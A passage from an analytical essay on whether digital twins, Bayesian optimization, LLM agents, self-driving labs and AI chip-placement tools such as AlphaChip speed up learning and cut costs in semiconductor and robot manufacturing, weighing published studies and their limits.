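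Silvaco, another software company, makes a stronger claim. Its *AI-Driven Fab Technology Co-Optimization* says customers can predict yield with the company's wafer twin "all without the need to run physical wafers". But the twin is built from manufacturing data, so the fab must already have made and measured wafers to get that data.

A twin could also save wafers by letting a fab test many changes at once. At the lower noise level that Bohn recorded at plant A, detecting a 1% gain takes about 1,400 wafers in each half of an experiment. If a twin identified twenty changes worth about 1% each, the fab could test them together with only about four wafers per half, because the combined gain would be about 20%. The experiment would not show which changes, if any, had done harm, but it would show whether the bundle was worth adopting.

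### A simulated pass rate is not a yield

The 87.2% in Lam's example is the share of simulated structures without a modelled failure. Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Window Optimization Of DRAM By Virtual Fabrication* uses "yield" similarly, for the share of virtual runs that fall inside chosen limits. Real yield is the share of finished chips that work. Each chip has billions of transistors, and a dust particle can ruin it even if every film has the right thickness.

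The chosen limits can also leave out important failures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Unraveling DRAM SAQP Process Complexity With Monte Carlo Virtual Fabrication* describes a simulation of quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four narrower ones. Uneven spacing between the lines is a common fault, and a simulated run passed if the unevenness was 7.5 nm or less. The highest pass rate was 83.89%, but that rate doesn't account for rough edges or lines that merge.

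To settle how far to trust such numbers, a chipmaker could simulate a set of recipe changes, record the predicted change in yield for each, run them all on real wafers, and publish both sets of numbers. Published tests like this are hard to find, though a chipmaker could have run one privately. According to the article on the gate-all-around twin, calibration keeps the model close to real manufacturing, but the article gives no yield from real wafers.

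Some published validation compares one calculation with another. *YAP+* (2025) presents a formula for the yield of hybrid bonding, in which a fab joins two chips directly through tiny copper pads. Its inputs include how far the pads are out of line, how deep they sit below the surface, and the sizes of stray particles. The researchers checked the formula against a Monte Carlo simulator built for the same process. This check can catch mistakes in the algebra, but it can't reveal a cause of failure that both the formula and the simulator leave out.

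Some evidence suggests that the gap between model and reality can be large. *OpenYield* (2025) reviewed 45 recent papers on predicting yield for SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and found that more than 85% used models that left out physical effects present in real circuits. It reports that algorithms with similar scores on simplified tests can differ by orders of magnitude on real circuits, and that some apparently optimal designs "fail catastrophically in practice". The papers simulate circuits rather than process steps, so the result does not apply directly to Lam's twin, but it shows that a research field can optimise against models that are too simple.

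### Where the models run out

Calibrating a simulation takes real wafers, and a new process has few of them. In the talk *Chips Making Chips*, Fried (2023), the head of Lam's simulation business, says that physics alone has "Too Many Unknowns" and calls process development "a Little Data World". A new material adds to the unknowns, because engineers may not know how fast it etches or what it reacts with until they try it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Digital Twins For Packaging*, Gianni Klesse of EMD Electronics, a supplier of chipmaking chemicals, says that models based on physics and chemistry are "almost always infeasible" for high-volume chemistry. His company instead uses machine learning models fitted to measured data and refits them regularly. The article adds that a poorly calibrated model can make a problem worse.

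Real wafers also vary from centre to edge, which a perfectly even baseline leaves out. *Virtual Semiconductor Fabrication* (Sarkar, Lowe and Vincent, 2025) uses a virtual transistor to study how such variation in etching and deposition affects performance. The study can show which variations matter most, but engineers still have to measure their size on real machines and feed the measurements into the simulation.

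Small errors can add up over many steps. Suppose ten steps each affect the width of the same gap, and the model is wrong by half a nanometre at each. If the errors are random and independent, the total is typically about 1.6 nm. If they are all in the same direction, it is 5 nm, which is two-thirds of the unevenness that the quadruple-patterning study allowed. A model can therefore be accurate to within a nanometre at every step and still wrongly predict whether a structure meets a limit.

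A twin can find unexpected failures that arise from interactions between things it models. In the quadruple-patterning study, several small deviations together made two lines merge, though each alone might not have. An engineer testing each setting separately could have missed this, but the simulation found it because it contained the geometry responsible. It could not have found a failure caused by something missing from the model, such as residue from a contaminated gas line or an unknown reaction. If the modelled failures account for 80% of a process's yield losses, engineers still need physical wafers to find the causes of the other 20%, even if the twin predicts all of the modelled ones perfectly.

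### Why more computing stops helping

Engineers can make a physical experiment more accurate by adding wafers, but running a simulation more often does not reduce the error from physics it leaves out. Suppose this error typically puts its predictions of yield gains off by 3 percentage points. The simulation will then get the direction wrong about 16% of the time for a change that really raises yield by 3 points, and about 37% of the time for a 1-point gain. Split-lot experiments at plant A in its best period were wrong about as often, and the simulation needs no wafers and no waiting.

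Simulation is therefore most useful early in a ramp, when the remaining gains are large compared with its error. Later, when most improvements are between 0.5% and 3%, engineers can no longer rely on it to tell good changes from bad.

A simple model shows what this means for cost. Suppose a fab has run 1,000 physical trials and its cost without simulation is 100. Each simulated trial gives a tenth as much information as a physical one, until the simulated total equals the information from 3,000 physical trials. Beyond this fidelity ceiling, more simulation adds no information. The table below shows how cost depends on computing at a 20% learning rate. Each row after the second has 50 times as many simulated trials as the one above.

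| Simulated trials | Physical trials plus equivalent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 600 | 1,060 | 98 |
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 64 |
| 1,500,000 | 4,000 | 64 |

The first 50-fold increase cuts cost by about a third and the second does nothing. A simulation that runs 50 times faster may therefore save a lot of money or none, depending on how close the fab already is to its ceiling. Shiely (2026) expects the bottleneck to move from running experiments to deciding which results to trust, and adds that no amount of simulation can replace measurements on real wafers. His blog post, *Manufacturing Intelligence*, was published by Siemens, which sells lithography software.

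What happens as the fab makes more wafers depends on whether the ceiling rises. The table below continues the example for two cases, assuming enough computing to reach the ceiling each time. If engineers calibrate the twin only once, the ceiling stays at 3,000. If they keep recalibrating it, the ceiling stays at three times the number of physical trials.

| Physical trials | Cost without simulation | Cost with a fixed ceiling | Cost with a ceiling that rises in step |
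|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 60 | 51 |
| 4,000 | 64 | 53 | 41 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 46 | 33 |
| 16,000 | 41 | 39 | 26 |
| 32,000 | 33 | 32 | 21 |

With a fixed ceiling, the gain is even weaker than a one-time shift. The fab gets a head start but then learns more slowly, with cost falling by only 7% over the first doubling. After five doublings, its cost advantage has shrunk from 36% to 3%, because by then it would have learned nearly everything the twin provided from ordinary experience. When the ceiling rises in step with physical trials, the fab keeps the 36% advantage, but its learning rate stays at 20%.

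The learning rate rises only if the ceiling grows faster than the number of physical trials. In this example, sustaining a 25% rate would require raising the ceiling from three simulated equivalents per physical trial to nearly seven after a tenfold increase in output, and to about 14 after a hundredfold increase. Each calibration wafer would have to improve the twin more than the one before.

Faster computers could help with this if engineers used them for more accurate physics instead of more runs, because better chemistry would leave fewer quantities to fit from wafers. But the computing time for a standard density functional calculation rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. A 55-fold speedup therefore allows about 3.8 times as many atoms, in a block only about 1.6 times as wide. Real surfaces in a fab have steps, impurities and damage from earlier processing that such a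 small block cannot fully represent.

Reusing calibration from one chip generation to the next would raise the ceiling more directly. Irwin and Klenow found that production experience mostly did not carry over, but the strength of a chemical bond is the same in every process. The parts of a digital twin based on such physics should carry over, while the parts fitted to a particular machine or recipe will need new test wafers each time.

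## Algorithms and AI agents that choose the experiments

Even with a good simulation, engineers have to decide which recipes to test on real wafers, and each test takes time and money. Algorithms can choose the recipes based on the results so far. Language models have recently begun to write recipes, and in some laboratories robots also carry out the experiments. If these methods reach a target in fewer trials than engineers do, a factory learns more from the same number of wafers.

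### How Bayesian optimization picks a trial

In Bayesian optimization, an algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to score untried settings, and proposes the one with the best score. Engineers run that trial, and the algorithm adds the result to its data and starts again.

The model is often a Gaussian process, and the score must account for both its prediction for a setting and how uncertain that prediction is. A common score is expected improvement, the average gain over the best result so far, counting any worse result as no gain. Suppose the best recipe so far rates 90 out of 100. The model predicts 91 for recipe A, give or take 0.5, and 88 for recipe B, give or take 6. The expected improvement is about 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so the algorithm tries B, although its predicted rating is lower. As results accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the algorithm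 concentrates on the most promising region.

Engineers usually change one or two settings at a time so they can tell what caused the result. This is slow when settings interact. Suppose the error of an etch is 10(x − y)² + (x + y − 10)², where x is the gas pressure and y is the power, in arbitrary units. The error is zero when both equal 5. If an engineer starts with both at zero and adjusts only the pressure, the error is lowest at a pressure of about 0.9, because beyond that the first term grows faster than the second shrinks. If the engineer then adjusts only the power, the best value is about 1.7. Each adjustment closes 18% of the remaining gap to 5, so closing 90% of it takes 12 adjustments, each of which needs several trials.

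An algorithm that varies both settings at once can do much better. A quadratic formula in two variables has six coefficients, so six well-placed trials are enough to find its best point if there is no noise. Real processes are less regular. A Gaussian process doesn't assume a particular formula, but it also gains by learning how settings act together.

### Lam's etching contest

The best-known test of the method in chipmaking comes from Lam Research. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The wafers were virtual. A simulator took 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its depth and width. A recipe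 won when all six measurements met their targets.

Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. These prices came from Lam's actual costs. Only about 0.003% of random recipes met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They progressed quickly at first, then slowed as they struggled to meet all six targets at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The best engineer met all six targets for $105,000.

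Kanarik and colleagues then ran three Bayesian optimization algorithms 100 times each. The algorithms started with a batch of 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching, then proposed one recipe at a time. The researchers stopped each run once its cost matched the best engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs had met the target by then. They let one run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

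In the last part of the contest, the best engineer worked first and an algorithm finished the job. The engineer also narrowed the range of settings to search, which raised a random recipe's odds of success about 90-fold, to 0.27%. When the handover came early, the algorithms were still more likely than not to cost more than the engineer working alone. The best time to hand over was later, once the engineer's rapid early progress had ended. With the best algorithm, the median cost was then $52,000, including the engineer's own trials. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a talk by a Lam executive who took part in the study, gives the success rate at that point as 99%.

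| Who chose the recipes | Cost to reach the target | Number of attempts behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 | 1 |
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 | 1 |
| Engineer first, then algorithm | $52,000 (median) | 100 |

Handing over even later raised the cost again, because the engineer's final trials were expensive and gave the algorithm little information. In the Silicon Semiconductor interview *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik explained that the algorithms could find winning recipes quickly by changing all the settings at once, but got lost in the full space of recipes unless a person had shown them where to look. A quadratic formula in 11 settings has 78 coefficients, and engineers typically develop a process with about a hundred trials, which provide little data for learning the full space from scratch.

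The cost rules also made each recipe more expensive for the algorithms. The engineers ran four recipes per batch on average, at $1,250 each, while the algorithms' recipes cost $2,000 each after the first batch. At those prices, the engineers' $105,000 covered about 84 recipes, and the $739,000 run by the algorithm alone used about 385. The algorithm alone therefore cost seven times as much as the engineers, but it ran only about five times as many recipes.

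Proposing one recipe at a time also takes longer. Gottscho says imaging an etched hole takes 12 to 120 hours. If each recipe is chosen only after the previous one has been imaged, 36 recipes need 36 rounds of imaging, which take 18 to 180 days. Testing 84 recipes in batches of four needs only 21 rounds. Some versions of Bayesian optimization propose several recipes at once, but each proposal then draws on fewer results.

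The main weakness of the contest as evidence is that its wafers were virtual. Kanarik and colleagues chose a simulator partly because variation in real wafers and machines would have made the results hard to interpret. In the simulator, measurements varied by about 2 nanometres between runs, on a hole that started 200 nanometres wide. In a real fab, noise can hide the small improvements that matter at the end of development, which is the stage where the algorithms did best. Kanarik and colleagues also found the best handover point only by trying several, and they say that predicting it is a problem to solve before the industry can use the method.

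Much of the later work has also stayed in simulation, which is cheaper and faster than real experiments. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) developed etch recipes in a simulated process and scored them on the same six measurements. By Gottscho's figures, a real recipe costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while a simulated one costs $0.11 and takes eight minutes. A surrogate model trained on about 240,000 simulated recipes, which cost $30,000, returns a result in about a thousandth of a second. Such a system allows cheap comparisons of algorithms, but a comparison without realistic noise may favour the wrong one.

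### Language models that write recipes

Lam's algorithms failed early because they started with no information about etching. Large language models are trained on a great deal of technical writing, so they might provide some of the guidance that the engineer did.

In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested AI agents on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each exposure stops adding material once the surface is full, so the film grows by the same amount in every cycle. The agents had to find the shortest exposure times that would fill the surface. They ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models, used a simulated reactor, and had no earlier data about the process.

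The agents declared success in 199 of 200 runs, but their answers varied a lot. For a process in which both gases react slowly, the GPT-5 agent used 18 trials on average when it started from exposures of 0.2 seconds, and settled on times that gave only 86% of full growth. When it started from 2 seconds, it used 8 trials and reached 99%. Yanguas-Gil found that the models reasoned soundly but were sometimes misled by their own earlier choices. The answer depended partly on the starting guess, which is a problem for a fab because it needs the same answer each time.

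Other studies apply language models to the software around manufacturing. *ORFS-agent* (2025) tunes a chip-design program, and it beat a standard Bayesian tuner by 1% to 3% with 40% fewer runs. *VPEvolve* (2026) writes recipes for correcting lithography masks in a commercial program, without printing any wafers. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026), a language model proposes simulator settings that bring simulated etch profiles closer to measurements of real wafers.

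Tests on real machines are rare. In a second paper, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), Yanguas-Gil reviews how researchers connect language models to laboratory equipment. The model usually writes instructions in a fixed format, ordinary software checks them and passes them to the machine, and the results go back to the model, which chooses the next step. He warns that the stakes are higher in chip manufacturing, where contamination can spread through several steps before anyone notices.

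The clearest result on real equipment comes from Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*. These mirrors are stacks of extremely thin alternating layers, and they work only if each pair of layers has the right thickness. The study used 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon, with a target of 6.85 nanometres per pair. An agent received the target and the deposition rates from the laboratory's records, then wrote recipes in the machine's own language. Before any deposition, the researchers decided that an error of 3% or less would count as a pass. People loaded the samples and entered all the measurements.

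| Run | Carbon time per layer (seconds) | Ruthenium time per layer (seconds) | Thickness per pair (nm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133.4 | 31.3 | 8.25 | 20.5% |
| 3 (same recipe) | 133.4 | 31.3 | 8.19 | 19.6% |
| 4 | 103.6 | 37.3 | 6.70 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 103.0 | 43.3 | 6.80 | 0.8% |

The first recipe failed because carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records showed. The agent worked out new rates from the measured films and succeeded on the next attempt.

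The correction is simple. The carbon layers were about 7.0 nanometres thick and should have been about 5.4, so shortening the deposition time in proportion gives about 102 seconds, close to the agent's 103.6. A run-to-run controller does similar arithmetic after each wafer. The agent's larger contribution was writing working machine code, recovering from a recurring pressure fault in five consecutive runs without help, and keeping the records. Its sessions cost $42 in model fees. The agent's work saves engineers' time, but it doesn't show that an agent can find a new recipe in fewer trials than an expert.

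The agent still needed a lot of supervision. Run 1 deposited nothing. In the first execution of run 2, an operator forgot to load a sample, and the machine completed the whole recipe on an empty holder because neither the agent nor the safety software could detect the mistake. The researchers changed the agent's instructions seven times. The agent also left a ruthenium base layer about a third too thin after measurements had shown the problem. The planned comparison with a recipe written by a person in the same software never took place. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. The study covered only four scored mirrors, one pair of materials and one machine, so it shows that the approach is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

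### Laboratories that run their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory combines an algorithm that chooses experiments with robots that carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much these systems speed up materials research. It measures the speedup by the acceleration factor, the number of trials a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100.

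Those figures depend heavily on the method the algorithm is compared with. Of the 33 acceleration factors in the review, 25 compare the algorithm with random trials, a regular grid or another method that ignores earlier results. Only seven come from separate physical experiments, and most of the others replay data from past experiments. The only factor that compares Bayesian optimization with human experts is 1.3, on a problem with a single variable, where the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10.

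Lam's contest shows how misleading a random baseline can be. Each random recipe had a 0.003% chance of reaching the target, so random search would need about 33,000 recipes on average. The algorithm that reached the target for $739,000 used about 385, an acceleration factor of more than 80, but it still lost badly to the engineer.

A test with 50 expert chemists, also in the review, matches Lam's result more closely. The chemists and a Bayesian optimizer each chose reaction conditions from a large set of existing results that covered ten variables. The chemists got 15% higher yields over the first five trials, but by the fifteenth the optimizer was ahead on average. It also found the best conditions within 50 trials, which none of the chemists did.

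Physical experiments with thin films also support combining people and algorithms. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a machine that grew gallium oxide films while Bayesian optimization chose the settings. A robot arm moved the samples inside the machine, but a person carried each finished film to the optical measurement. Penkov and colleagues report that a person following growth rules drawn from the optimizer's data made a less disordered film than the optimizer did, with a disorder measure of 163 versus 182.

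The largest experiment of this kind is in biology. Researchers at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, in four copies, and software rejected designs that the robots couldn't run. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

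Six rounds of experiments took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project included more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The cost per gram of protein fell 40%, from $698, the best published figure, to $422. Protein per litre rose 27%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from GPT-5's choices. Between the third and fourth rounds, people switched to a new DNA design, improved the cell extract, gave the model internet access and analysis software, and showed it the paper with the $698 recipe. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump in performance that followed to all of these changes together.

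The cost breakdown also leaves it unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's mixtures. Cell extract and DNA make up over 90% of the cost of the published recipe. Ginkgo's procedure used 25% extract instead of the recipe's 30%, and a little over half as much DNA. The cost of a litre of mixture fell by about $390, and the ingredients other than extract and DNA account for only about $65 of that. GPT-5's mixtures may well have helped the reactions work with less extract and DNA, but the experiment did not separate that effect from the laboratory's own improvements. The $698 also comes from the earlier team's published results, so the comparison is not a side-by-side test.

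The robots searched under different conditions from those used to score the winners. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, which people filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the plates used for the search. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to oxygen. As in a fab, it matters how closely a test matches real conditions, although here the recipe did better in the more realistic test. The team also tried one of the improved mixtures on twelve other proteins and detected nine, six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists among the limitations the focus on one protein and one system, and the need for people to improve procedures and handle ingredients.

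Fabs can't copy this approach directly, because their trials are too expensive. At the published recipe's cost, the ingredients for each reaction in these plates cost about three cents, and a plate gives results in about a day. At Lam's price of $1,000 per recipe, 36,000 trials would cost $36 million, before counting machine time. The project is closer to what a fab could do with a good simulator than to what it could do with wafers.

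Each trial cost three cents, but the results were noisy. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%. After people changed several ingredient solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, the typical variation fell to 17%.

### Whether the advantage grows

Random search, the baseline in many of these studies, is also the search method in Muth's model. An algorithm that always needed a sixth as many trials would therefore shift the cost curve down once, by 44% at a 20% learning rate.

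But engineers don't search at random, and the 20% learning rate already reflects their skill. Algorithms gain less over an expert than over random search. Lam's engineer-first method halved the cost of developing a recipe. The same gain on every trial in a fab would cut the fab's costs by 20%, and an acceleration factor of 1.3 would cut them by 8%.

Both figures are also probably too high for a whole fab, because an algorithm that has to wait for finished chips can update only a few times a year.

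The learning rate would change only if the algorithm's advantage grew with output. To keep the rate at 25% instead of 20%, a method that is six times as efficient today would have to be about 11 times as efficient after output had grown tenfold, and 22 times as efficient after it had grown a hundredfold.

Complexity is one way this could happen. Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration tends to rise with the number of variables. Random trials cover a large space thinly, so knowing where to look helps more. But the pattern is weaker than the overall claim implies when their 33 results are sorted into groups.

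| Number of variables | Results | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5–6 | 7 | 5 |
| 7–10 | 6 | 9 |

The increase comes between three and four variables, with no clear rise after that. The data don't show a steady increase, but they can't rule one out, because the groups are small and the studies differ in materials, algorithms and baselines. None of the problems has more than ten variables, while a chip process has hundreds of steps, each with its own settings.

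Even if algorithms speed up process development, the learning rate might only stay where it is. Gottscho's slides show that the number of possible recipes has grown enormously since 1970, to something like Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10²³), as chip features shrank. If new processes keep adding settings, development gets harder for engineers while algorithms become more useful. The algorithms would then partly offset a slowdown, much as the industry's growing research effort has done.

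Within one process, the gain appears to be temporary. Adesiji and colleagues also compared the algorithm's best result with that of random search after the same number of trials. The algorithm's lead was largest after about 10 to 20 trials per variable, then shrank as random search caught up. For Lam's 11 settings, the peak would come at roughly 110 to 220 trials. In their simulations, noise hardly changed the size of the lead but, on the most complicated problems, greatly increased the number of trials needed to reach it.

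The best evidence on the other side is Lam's contest, in which the algorithms became more useful relative to the engineer as the target got closer. That kind of advantage could steepen a learning curve, but the contest ended when the recipe met a fixed target. Lam could test the idea by tightening the targets several times and recording whether the algorithm's saving over the engineer kept growing.

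Better language models could also raise efficiency year by year, whatever the factory's output. In Yanguas-Gil's tests, GPT-5 usually needed fewer trials than the older o3, although it sometimes stopped too early. Easy problems leave limited room for improvement. From a good starting guess, the GPT-5 agent already finished in about five to nine trials, and Penkov's agent passed on its first corrected recipe. Since any recipe needs at least one real trial to confirm it, a task that now takes five trials can speed up by at most a factor of five. Larger gains must come from problems that still take engineers a hundred trials or more, but published comparisons with experts on those problems are few and mostly simulated.

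## AI in product design and assembly

The methods covered so far improve how a factory makes a product whose design is fixed. AI can also change the design, and robots that run AI software can do some of the assembly. A better design can make later improvements easier to find, but every new design makes some of the factory's experience useless.

### How a design affects later learning

In the search model, a design tool can change the learning rate by removing dependencies between parts. A tool that only removes parts shortens the slow start, which produces a one-time shift but doesn't change the later learning rate.

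Merging two parts into one may lower a product's cost without raising its learning rate. Suppose the bracket and the motor housing in a robot's arm have to change together, and each would be fairly easy to improve alone (γ = 1). The learning rate for the pair is then 29%. If a design tool replaces them with a single casting that is as easy to improve as either part was, the rate rises to 50%. If the casting is as hard to improve as the two together (γ = 2), the rate stays at 29%. This seems more likely when the casting has to carry the load, hold the motor and shed heat, because a change in its shape affects all three. The casting may still be cheaper, since it needs no bolts or joining.

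Dependencies are also hard to count. McNerney and colleagues point out that engineers can map a product by whole systems, such as the fuel system, or by individual parts, and that the two maps generally give different values for design complexity. A company claiming that its software simplified a design would have to map the design at the same level of detail before and after.

A factory that switches to a new design also loses some of what it learned making the old one. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that only some of a firm's experience carries over from one generation of aircraft to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that little carries over between generations of memory chips. The table shows the effect on a factory with a 20% learning rate that switches designs after making 10,000 units. Each entry is how much cheaper the new design would have to be than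 the old one, given equal experience with both, for its unit cost to match what the old design would have cost by then.

| Share of experience that carries over | Saving needed on the first new unit | After 10,000 new units | After 90,000 new units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 52% | 18% | 3% |
| 1% | 77% | 20% | 3% |

The setback from switching to a new design hardly matters if the factory makes that design for long enough. But AI that makes design faster and cheaper will tempt firms to redesign more often. A firm that switched every 10,000 units would have less time to recover from each setback, so each new design would have to be much better to justify the change.

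### What AI tools do for chip designers

A chip design begins as a description of what the circuit should do. Software turns that description into logic cells, decides where each one goes, and connects them with wires. AI tools now help with several of these steps.

Placement is the chip design task of deciding where components go. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, among hundreds of thousands or millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros determine how long the wires are, and long wires slow the chip and use more power. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all, so placement suits a search algorithm.

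Verification means checking that a design does what it should before anyone makes masks for it. Hundreds of engineers may work on this for one chip, writing tests and tracing the errors they reveal. An error they miss can force the company to make new masks and wait months for new wafers. Kumar reports that at a conference in September 2026, an executive at the chipmaker Marvell said AI creates the most value in verification, because a design that isn't right the first time can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in delay. A manager at AMD said AI also shows when software for a chip can't be made any faster, which helps hardware designers see what to change, but neither speaker gave a measured saving.

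Designers can also fit the circuit to what the fab makes well. They can leave wider gaps between wires where there is room, add spare connections between layers, or avoid shapes that print badly. Of the three uses, this one affects yield most directly, but without yield data outsiders can't tell how much AI adds to the rules designers already follow.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known AI placement tool is Google's AlphaChip. It divides the chip's area into a grid, and a neural network puts the macros on the grid one at a time. A simpler program then arranges clusters of small cells around them. The finished layout gets a score based on estimated wire length, cell density, and wiring congestion. The network learns from the scores and tries again, a method called reinforcement learning. In 2021 the developers claimed in the journal *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to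 produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every important measure.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with results up to November 2025) is the most thorough outside test of AlphaChip. It compares AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial placement tool from the software company Cadence, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps the ones that help. Early on, it also keeps some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor layout. The team did 80 annealing runs in parallel and regularly replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

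They then put every layout through the same commercial software to finish the chip and measure the result. The table shows one of their larger designs, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre technology. "Late signals" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines, so lower is better. The team counted one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones when calculating computing time.

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Late signals (nanoseconds) | Computing time (processor-hours) |
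|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial tool | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | none (under 12 hours' work) |

AlphaChip did better on a smaller processor in the same technology, where its signals were late by a total of 52 nanoseconds, against 197 for the commercial tool and 47 for the expert. It beat annealing on this measure in six of nine cases, but annealing gave shorter wires in seven. On the larger designs, the human experts' layouts were better overall in five of six cases.

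Google had rejected an earlier version of this test in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), complaining that the critics had not run the method as *Nature* described it. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google's researchers objected that AlphaChip had not been trained on other chips first, that the test had used too little computing and may have stopped training too soon, and that it had covered only older technologies. The revised test addresses most of these objections. It uses the model that Google trained on 20 blocks of its own chips, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and about ten times as many parallel jobs to collect training data as before. It also adds designs in 7-nanometre technology.

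The team's comparison has some weaknesses. They used half as many data-collecting jobs as the *Nature* paper, though they cite Google's statement that extra jobs only make training faster. For the one 7-nanometre design that Google has published, they could compare wire length and AlphaChip's own score but not power or speed. They were also defending their earlier conclusions. Still, they have published their data and scripts, while Google has not fully released its own, and as of November 2025 the team knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by outsiders.

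Google's main reply is that AlphaChip is in use. Goldie and colleagues say that chips across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contain AlphaChip layouts, and that other chipmakers have extended the method. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that the chipmaker MediaTek planned to use AlphaChip, and that Google says *Nature*'s investigation ended in Google's favour. The article also reports that an outside expert withdrew a commentary praising the original paper, and that the critic Igor Markov thinks none of the major concerns have been answered.

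Production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what a commercial tool would have produced in twenty minutes. On the public evidence, AlphaChip works but has no general advantage over older methods, and it uses far more computing power.

One reason may be the score AlphaChip learns from. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design with measurements of the finished chip. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the score reached 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for late signals. Past a certain quality, the network was therefore improving a score that had almost no relation to the chip's speed. Simulated process experiments have the same limit.

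Researchers are still working on this problem in 2026. *DiversePlace* (2026) notes that most learned placement tools still optimise estimated wire length, and that researchers usually check speed and wiring only afterwards. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from expert layouts, since experts also consider factors such as power delivery. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a model that can read images to guide an existing placement tool, and tests this method mainly on benchmarks from 2004 and 2005 contests. Cheng and colleagues criticise much of the field for relying on such old designs and not measuring finished chips.

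### Faster design and cheaper manufacture

A better layout lowers manufacturing cost mainly by making the chip smaller. More chips then fit on each wafer, and each is less likely to have a defect. If defects land at random and a chip has 0.5 of them on average, its yield is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Shrinking the chip's area by 10% raises yield to 64% and fits 11% more chips on the wafer. The fab gets 17% more working chips per wafer, and each costs about 14% less. As the fab removes defects, the saving falls towards 10%.

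The differences between placement methods are much smaller than that. In the four-core design, the commercial tool's logic cells took up 1.4% less area than AlphaChip's. Even if the whole chip shrank by 1.4%, each wafer would yield only about 2% more working chips. This gain happens once per design, so it doesn't change the learning rate.

Faster design saves money, but mostly outside the fab. A design that costs $300 million adds $300 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, and $3 if it sells a hundred million. Halving the design cost would make specialised chips for small markets, including chips for robots, much cheaper. It would make almost no difference to the cost of a memory chip that sells in the billions.

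### Robots and other machines

There is little evidence that AI-driven design makes robots cheaper to build. Useful measurements would compare the number of parts, the mass and the assembly time before and after a redesign, but press accounts of the new humanoid factories give capacity and line speed instead. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, is trying to bring its cost below $20,000 per robot, but that saving would come from a combination of better design, larger volume and cheaper components.

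To test whether an AI tool makes products easier to assemble, a company could publish two designs for a robot joint or arm that do the same job, one by its engineers and one by the AI tool, and have the same workers assemble both. Engineers have been cutting part counts without AI for decades, so they would need as much time and freedom to start over as the AI tool gets. The AlphaChip dispute shows why a strong comparison matters, since AlphaChip looked impressive in 2021 when compared with a weaker version of annealing.

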